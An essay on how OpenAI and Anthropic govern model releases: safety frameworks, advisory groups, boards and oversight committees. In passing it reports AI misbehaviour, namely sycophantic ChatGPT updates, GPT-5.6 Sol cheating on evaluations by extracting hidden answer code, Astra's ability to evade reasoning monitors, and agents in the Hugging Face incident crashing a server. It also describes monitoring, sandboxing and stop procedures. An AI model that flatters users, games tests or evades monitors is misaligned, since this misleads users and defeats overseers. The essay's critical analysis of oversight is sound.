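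OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI also changed what could block a launch. Until then, the safety tests that could stop one had mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company had tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but mainly to track progress. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was expert opinion and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let some volunteers try certain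 models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

OpenAI has kept at least part of this promise. Its April 2025 release notes gave little information about what had changed. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which OpenAI published with an update to two existing models, covered subjects including hallucination, deception and mental health. Outsiders still can't tell from the published tests whether a bad result would have stopped the update.

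### Pass marks and expert judgement

The best argument for fixed pass marks is that a company can set them before it knows the results or feels the pressure of a launch date. In May 2024, OpenAI's rule was that it would not release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the score back down. Outsiders can check a rule like that more easily than they can check Anthropic's decisions about its capability thresholds, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says come down to "vibes". He agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biology threshold, but wanted to know what score would have put it over. Unless that score is defined, a company can approve many small increases in risk and never reach a point where it has to stop.

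The best argument for expert judgement is that tests cover only what someone thought to measure, and their results can be hard to interpret. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating, so the same runs could have passed or failed a fixed threshold. Experts can also notice a problem that has no test yet, as the Model Behavior team did.

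But reviewers can also use judgement to excuse a bad result. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and because it measured the model's effect on simulated people. These are fair objections, but they would apply equally to a low score, which therefore shouldn't count as evidence in the model's favour.

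A company can reduce this problem by letting either kind of evidence stop a launch. Experts could then block a model that passed its tests, but they could not approve one that failed unless the company first fixed the model or publicly replaced the test. OpenAI's 2025 promise covers the experts' power to block. Such a rule would cause more false alarms, but it is hard to estimate how many, because OpenAI has not said how often its testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about most of those updates, trusting the user trial in April 2025 was a more reasonable mistake than it now appears.

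## OpenAI's executive decision and its Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The latest published version appears to be version 2, from April 15, 2025. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides.

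The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to some agents that only its staff use. It also applies when OpenAI changes the terms of an existing release so much that the earlier safety reports no longer apply, for example by publishing the weights. It covers small updates only if they make a model unexpectedly more capable, so the Safety Advisory Group would probably not have had to review the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. In unclear cases, the group decides whether the framework applies.

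### The two reports

The group works from two documents. The Capabilities Report contains the results of the automated tests and anything reviewers need to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm. For each, it describes the safeguards and how well they work. It also covers the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence. Many launches reuse safeguards from earlier ones, so this report may need little new testing.

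Version 2 doesn't assign either report to a team. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), gave this work to a Preparedness team, which was to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's denial. OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

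Nobody disputes that senior staff now handle these subjects separately, but people disagree about whether those staff still form a team. Either arrangement would comply with version 2. Separate owners may know their subjects better, but they could miss a danger that comes from a combination of abilities, so it becomes more important that the Safety Advisory Group reviews all the results together.

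### What the group can recommend

After reading the Capabilities Report, the group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower and more expensive tests such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or a narrower release. It can first ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence.

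The Safety Advisory Group comes closest to rejecting a launch when it finds the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. In 2023, the company added that a pause would be a last resort, though it might be necessary. A member who wants to stop a launch therefore has to explain why a less disruptive measure would not be enough.

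The company's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for a year and can be reappointed, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The 2023 version said leadership would consult the board about appointments, but version 2 leaves this out. The chief executive can therefore choose the members and the chair, and decline to reappoint any member. The rules do little to protect members who give unwelcome advice.

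### What the chief executive can do with the advice

In the framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can approve or reject the group's recommendations. The chief executive could therefore hold back a model that the group would release, or release one that the group thinks is unsafe.

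The rule is that a dangerous model must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and the chief executive has the final say on whether they are sufficient. A chief executive who concludes that the group is wrong about the safeguards can therefore release the model against its advice without breaking the rule.

The group can't delay a launch either. OpenAI wrote that leadership can decide without the group's participation, and that the group cannot "filibuster". If the group asks for two more weeks of tests, the chief executive can approve the launch without those tests.

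If the chief executive overruled the group, there would be a record inside the company, because OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports it gives the group and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. The public might not learn of the disagreement, because OpenAI promises to publish its own reasons for a major deployment but not the group's recommendation.

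It is also unclear how far California's law on following published frameworks applies to these rules, because OpenAI designated its separate governance framework, not the Preparedness Framework, under that law. The two overlap, but a launch that broke a rule found only in the Preparedness Framework might not be illegal.

The framework's fast track is meant for sudden dangers, not urgent launches. If OpenAI's understanding of a risk changes quickly, the group can process a report urgently while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI set no deadline for this process. The 2023 version gave an example in which staff forecast that a model in training will reach the Critical level within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until safeguards are ready.

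The warning can be much shorter than that. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that tests over the previous few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

### High and Critical capability

OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. The definitions differ between the three areas the framework tracks.

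| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
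| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model with High capability needs security controls against theft. If that capability is in biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before public release. For High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

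A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, so OpenAI must halt further work on such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 doesn't contain that standard, and its detailed lists of safeguards cover only the High level.

ailabwatch calls even the High standard "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That would be a reasonable demand at any level of danger, and it gives reviewers no limit to apply. OpenAI also requires a measure of effectiveness and a pass mark for each safeguard, so the Safety Advisory Group has more specific criteria to apply. But OpenAI chooses the pass marks for each deployment, and outsiders can't tell from the framework how strict they will be.

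### How a Critical model can be released

The 2023 framework had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. With its safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or lower to be released, and high or lower to be developed further. OpenAI could therefore release a model that was critical without safeguards if the safeguards brought its score down to medium. OpenAI noted that limiting access to trusted users might achieve this.

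The main change in 2025 was to the test that the safeguards have to pass. Under the old rule, the remaining risk had to fall to a level with a published definition. In cybersecurity, for example, "medium" meant that a model could make skilled attackers much faster but could not develop valuable attacks on well-defended systems by itself. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive only have to judge that the remaining risk is low enough.

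OpenAI had a reason to drop the old test, in which staff were supposed to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI later called this approach flawed. A model can refuse every question in such a test and still answer an attacker who words the request differently. The test also doesn't account for monitoring that catches an attacker after a few attempts. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, which is probably a better way to find weaknesses, but it could have done this and still kept a fixed limit on the remaining risk.

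Version 2 is stricter in some respects. The 2023 definition of Critical cyber capability included finding and exploiting flaws "across all software projects", whereas the current one requires this only in many well-defended critical systems, so a model can reach the threshold sooner. ailabwatch also welcomed Version 2's attention to models misbehaving during internal use.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm, that many of the solutions had to come from society, and that it would handle the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. One critic, thezvi, replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response did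 not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. The 2023 version had defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. A model with that ability would now cross a threshold in the framework only if it was also dangerous in one of the tracked areas.

OpenAI also gave less priority to safety drills, which it had promised in 2023 to run at least once a year. The drills were meant to practise its response to emergencies and test how well that response would hold up under "the pressures of our business or our culture". Version 2 replaces them with continuous red-teaming, which tests the model and its safeguards but not how executives behave when a launch is at stake.

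Astra was the first model to go through the Critical rules. OpenAI judged that its safeguards, which included limits on who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, reduced the risk enough for release. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch on September 3, OpenAI acknowledged that models like Astra could, under adversarial conditions, evade the monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI's tests also showed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. The framework gives no formula for weighing these findings against each other.

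OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published sixteen days before the launch, still described the update as a plan. The company therefore seems to have worked out its Critical safeguards while preparing to release a Critical model. The safeguards may be good, but OpenAI lost the main benefit of writing rules in advance, which is that the people writing them don't yet have a launch to protect.

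### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in response to a competitor. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

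- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI argues that such a release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If a rival's model will help with a cyberattack, an attacker OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. OpenAI's strict safeguards would then inconvenience legitimate users while preventing few attacks. The company says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

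These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then respond to OpenAI, and others could follow, each judging that its own change made little difference. Attackers would also gain from having a second weakly protected model, since the first developer might ban them or fix its safeguards. The requirement that OpenAI consider the overall risk could address these problems, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it.

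The vague standard for safeguards makes the clause harder to police. Outsiders don't know how much remaining risk OpenAI normally accepts, so they would struggle to measure how far it had lowered its standard. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary reviews. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to judge OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient without using the clause, and OpenAI would not have to announce that this had happened. OpenAI publicly justified releasing Astra by citing its own safeguards, not anything a rival had done.

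### The new requirements for training

OpenAI's newest safety requirements apply mostly before release. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training, and on August 18, 2026 it set out the conditions for continuing. Staff must run model-written code in stronger sandboxes and isolate riskier work from the internet. They also need better evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. For Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that could block internal use, then a period of restricted use before more staff got access.

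Monitoring is the most demanding of these requirements, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. By contrast, the chief executive can launch a model while the Safety Advisory Group is still uncertain about it.

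OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place. A month later, it was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training. On November 18, it described its precautions from training to public release in more detail. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

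## OpenAI's board and the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model, but only if the directors hear about the launch in time. They apparently did not hear in time about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

Helen Toner, then a director, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said in a video deposition, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, who also sat on the board, testified that it had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reported.

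Neither witness was neutral. Toner voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But both described what they themselves had or hadn't heard, and their accounts agree. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman refused to concede at the trial that the board had fired him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Even if he is right, a board can't stop a launch if miscommunication keeps it from finding out in time.

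Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said she had thought OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra. Some of the directors' doubts concerned Altman's assurances about safety approvals. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle how well Altman had informed the board.

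### From reversal to delay

Altman came back within days of his firing, on the condition that the old board leave. He testified that he wanted a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, is the only director from that time who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

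OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, gave the new board formal power to reverse leadership's decisions, including those about launches. It also promised the board monthly reports to keep directors informed, after the board hadn't known about ChatGPT's launch beforehand. No reversal has become public.

On May 28, 2024, the board created a Safety and Security Committee led by the board's chair, Bret Taylor. The other directors on it were D'Angelo, Altman, and the lawyer Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board.

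This committee could only advise. It was also poorly placed to judge the decisions of the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he was a member and the five employees on it worked for him. The board formed it shortly after Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, left and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" for "shiny products". *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) suggested that OpenAI later removed Altman from the committee to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

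Sam Altman left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", including the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

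That wording left unclear whether the committee could delay a launch by itself or needed the rest of the board. OpenAI also promised briefings only on "major" releases and did not define the word. The committee, like the Safety Advisory Group, might therefore never have seen the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its legal structure to raise money more easily. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company after the change, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation keeps control through special Class N shares, which let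 it appoint and remove the company's directors.

To recapitalize, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate in the state, while Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which for OpenAI means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and made several commitments about the Safety and Security Committee, among others.

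The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) places the committee in the Foundation rather than in the company whose models it reviews, and describes its powers much more clearly than OpenAI's 2024 announcement did. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within the risk thresholds. It could therefore block the release of a model that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended and Altman had approved, without having to show that anyone had broken the Preparedness Framework.

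The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which may amount to a veto over launches. The details are in a separate, unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as safety and security matters, or what happens if the committee hasn't finished its review by the launch date.

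Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He also receives all the information the company's directors regularly receive, and any additional information they get about safety and security.

When the committee or the company's board deals with safety and security, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests, so they can't approve an unsafe model to avoid losing money from a delay. But a director could still vote for a quick launch if he or she sincerely believes that keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival serves humanity.

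### What the states can enforce

The California memorandum is a binding agreement. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. If the Foundation's board abolished the committee, or the company ignored its order to halt a release, the attorney general could sue. The memorandum sets no fines, so a court would have to decide the remedy.

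California can enforce the committee's powers more easily than it can make the committee use them. The memorandum does not give the attorney general the power to hold back a model or order the committee to do so. A committee that approved every model after a short discussion might well be complying, unless its members had breached their general duties of loyalty and care as directors.

The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require consent. For some larger changes, the Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice. These include a change of control, a new mission for the company, and a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. The state also gets regular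 meetings with senior company staff and with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, though the memorandum doesn't provide for meetings with the Safety and Security Committee.

Delaware obtained similar commitments as a condition of not objecting, including advance notice of significant governance changes and the committee's power to halt releases. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, would hold OpenAI to its safety responsibilities.

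Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirm powers his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). If so, the main gain was that OpenAI can no longer take those powers away quietly. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, one of the restructuring's strongest critics, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

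The arrangement could still weaken. The Foundation's control over the company is assured only while it holds the Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. The memorandum made Kolter the committee's chair at the time of the restructuring, but it doesn't stop the board from later choosing another chair who sits only on the Foundation's board.

### The present members

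The committee appears to have five members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he would not take part in any model evaluations or in anything involving OpenAI.

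Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

Like Kolter, Christiano is only an observer on the company's board. This matters because the agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only the Foundation. Delaware asked for two such directors, including Kolter, so Christiano's appointment seems to meet its condition. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. A court might not insist on this,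 since a newcomer is at least as independent of the company as a long-serving director who gives up a seat on the company's board.

### What the committee has done

OpenAI has publicly linked only one model, o1, to a completed review by the committee. In September 2024 it said the committee had examined the safety criteria for o1 and the model's safety test results. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four days before it announced the committee's new powers, so the committee probably did this work when it could only advise.

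In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. On May 12, 2026, however, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that on many other occasions the committee had held up a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

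Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee has real influence. It suggests that launches wait for the committee's final review, which would make the review a release gate in practice. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony and accepts it as a sign that OpenAI is honouring the committee's power to halt releases, though the critics' only evidence for this is Kolter's own account.

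In the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't name the two models or say how long they were delayed. His account would fit a committee that held back a flagship model for a month against Altman's wishes, or a much less powerful one that asked for three more days on a minor product. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Executives may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may never have asked them for a major concession.

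The committee isn't known to have permanently stopped a release. OpenAI presented its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. If that is right, the committee must at least have let Astra launch, but its reasons are not public. Its view of the original Astra would be especially interesting because OpenAI had no published standard for Critical safeguards.

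### Time and staff

Critics doubt that the committee can do its job with part-time members. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs a company, and both may have to judge technical evidence that OpenAI's full-time staff took weeks to produce. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it has hired people for its grants and general operations. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who signed the group's report, had said in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

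Taylor, who chairs both boards, added to the critics' concerns when he testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its oversight role. But a committee that does no research of its own can still need help checking the company's research.

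Under the California memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. So if the committee lacks staff, the board has probably not insisted on getting more. But staff on loan from the company would be reviewing their own employer's work, so the Foundation would do better to hire some of its own.

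Kolter's testimony partly answers the objection. He said the committee asks for missing data and refuses to finish its review until it has them, which a few part-time directors can do. This works best for problems that someone has already found. The committee would have much more trouble noticing that a test was badly designed or had never been run. Kolter has also described a very wide remit, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to users' mental health, which would be a lot for five part-time people to follow closely, though Christiano's technical knowledge should help.

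### Management's briefings

The old board complained that it couldn't rely on what management told it, and the committee still gets much of its information from management. Kolter's observer rights are of limited help because he receives what the company's directors receive, so he won't see anything executives withhold from them. OpenAI has promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams, which could give it another source of information, although those teams also report to management.

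The Hugging Face incident shows how much can happen that briefings to the committee may not cover. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on June 27, 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. These decisions were within the committee's remit, which covers the development of models as well as their release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about them before the attack. Executives couldn't have briefed it on everything, because OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

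OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by September 11, when Sizov's article appeared. He testified in May that the committee asks for more data. That is a reasonable reply to the worry about incomplete launch briefings, but it doesn't cover an incident that nobody thought to report. The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November are more promising, because the committee will see Transluce's complete findings.

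### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Until Christiano arrived, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it overlapped the boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. One advantage is that directors who know the company's plans can see a risky launch coming months ahead, while a committee of outsiders might learn of it only at the final review.

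But the people who approve the company's commercial plans may also have to delay a product those plans depend on. Of the committee's five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman appear to sit on both boards. If the committee decides by majority vote, those three could outvote Kolter and Christiano. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website.

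The California memorandum tries to manage this conflict through the rule about considering only the mission and annual training on directors' duties to each board. The news site CalMatters reported in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (Route Fifty, 2025) that OpenAI had not responded when asked for more detail on how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Kolter's reply is again his testimony that nobody resisted the committee's requests, which is mildly reassuring about the past. But the overlap would matter most in a dispute serious enough for the company to resist those requests.

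In such a dispute, the Foundation's strongest power would be to replace the company's directors. Most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their colleagues. Altman sits on both boards, and Musk's lawyer told the court that Altman was also chief executive of both organisations. When asked at the trial whether he could fire himself, Altman eventually said, "I have no present intent of doing so."

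## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, board and trust

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the release decision with an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, both must approve the assessment of the risks. The board of directors normally hears of their decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect most of the directors.

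Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems.

### From draft to decision

The main document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Specialist staff assess the models for each risk and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. Amodei and the officer receive these criticisms with the report, which makes it harder for the drafters to hide an objection.

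The two of them decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust. At least 200 employees also get the full report, and most other staff get a version with a few redactions.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic based its case about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) on eight claims, which critics can challenge separately. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review this assessment, and included the review in the report. Claude may well have found mistakes, but its review is questionable evidence about whether Claude itself can be trusted.

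The comparison of risks with benefits is easier to skew in favor of a launch. In its first report, from February 2026, Anthropic discussed the benefits of operating as a frontier company, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. Almost any successful model helps Anthropic stay at the frontier, so this argument supports nearly every launch.

### When the board and trust must approve

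The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, so either can refuse. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose. For example, if a new model would help terrorists make a weapon but a rival's model already helps them just as much, the absolute risk is high, but the marginal risk of releasing the new model may be low.

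Whenever Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute risk is high and its own case rests even partly on marginal risk, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good would come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic doesn't define "a major role", and the officer interprets the policy where it is unclear, so the two people whose power the exception limits will usually decide whether it applies. They can avoid it by concluding that the absolute risk is low. A trustee who disagrees may not see the report until those two people have approved it.

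### Launches between reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it is launching a model. The August report covers the period up to July 15, so the next report will cover models released in the autumn, such as Fable 5.2. Anthropic changed the rules in July to allow this gap of up to 30 days between the end of the period covered and publication, because it wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards.

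The system card is the main public document for a single launch. If the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must also publish an analysis of how the new model changes its earlier conclusions. For a model that only its staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish this analysis after it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

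The officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions. The steps of drafting, criticism and notice to the board apply to Risk Reports, and Anthropic sets out no equivalent for a single launch. It has promised the trust regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, so the trustees may well know about a model before its release, though the policy doesn't guarantee it.

### The earlier promise to pause

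Until February 2026, Anthropic's decisions depended on specific safeguards, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

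Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI has a similar clause on rivals.

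In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four lapses:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tests of whether a model could work on its own, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers.
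- The tests in one area weren't designed to show the promised safety margin, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic said that all four cases posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more serious, because leaving them out can make a model look less capable than it is and so keep it below a threshold. In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the rule. It doubled the interval between tests to six months, clarified the passage about replacing tests, and stopped requiring the margin. Each change may have been sensible, but a company that keeps rewriting the rules it misses can eventually comply without changing its practices.

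### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

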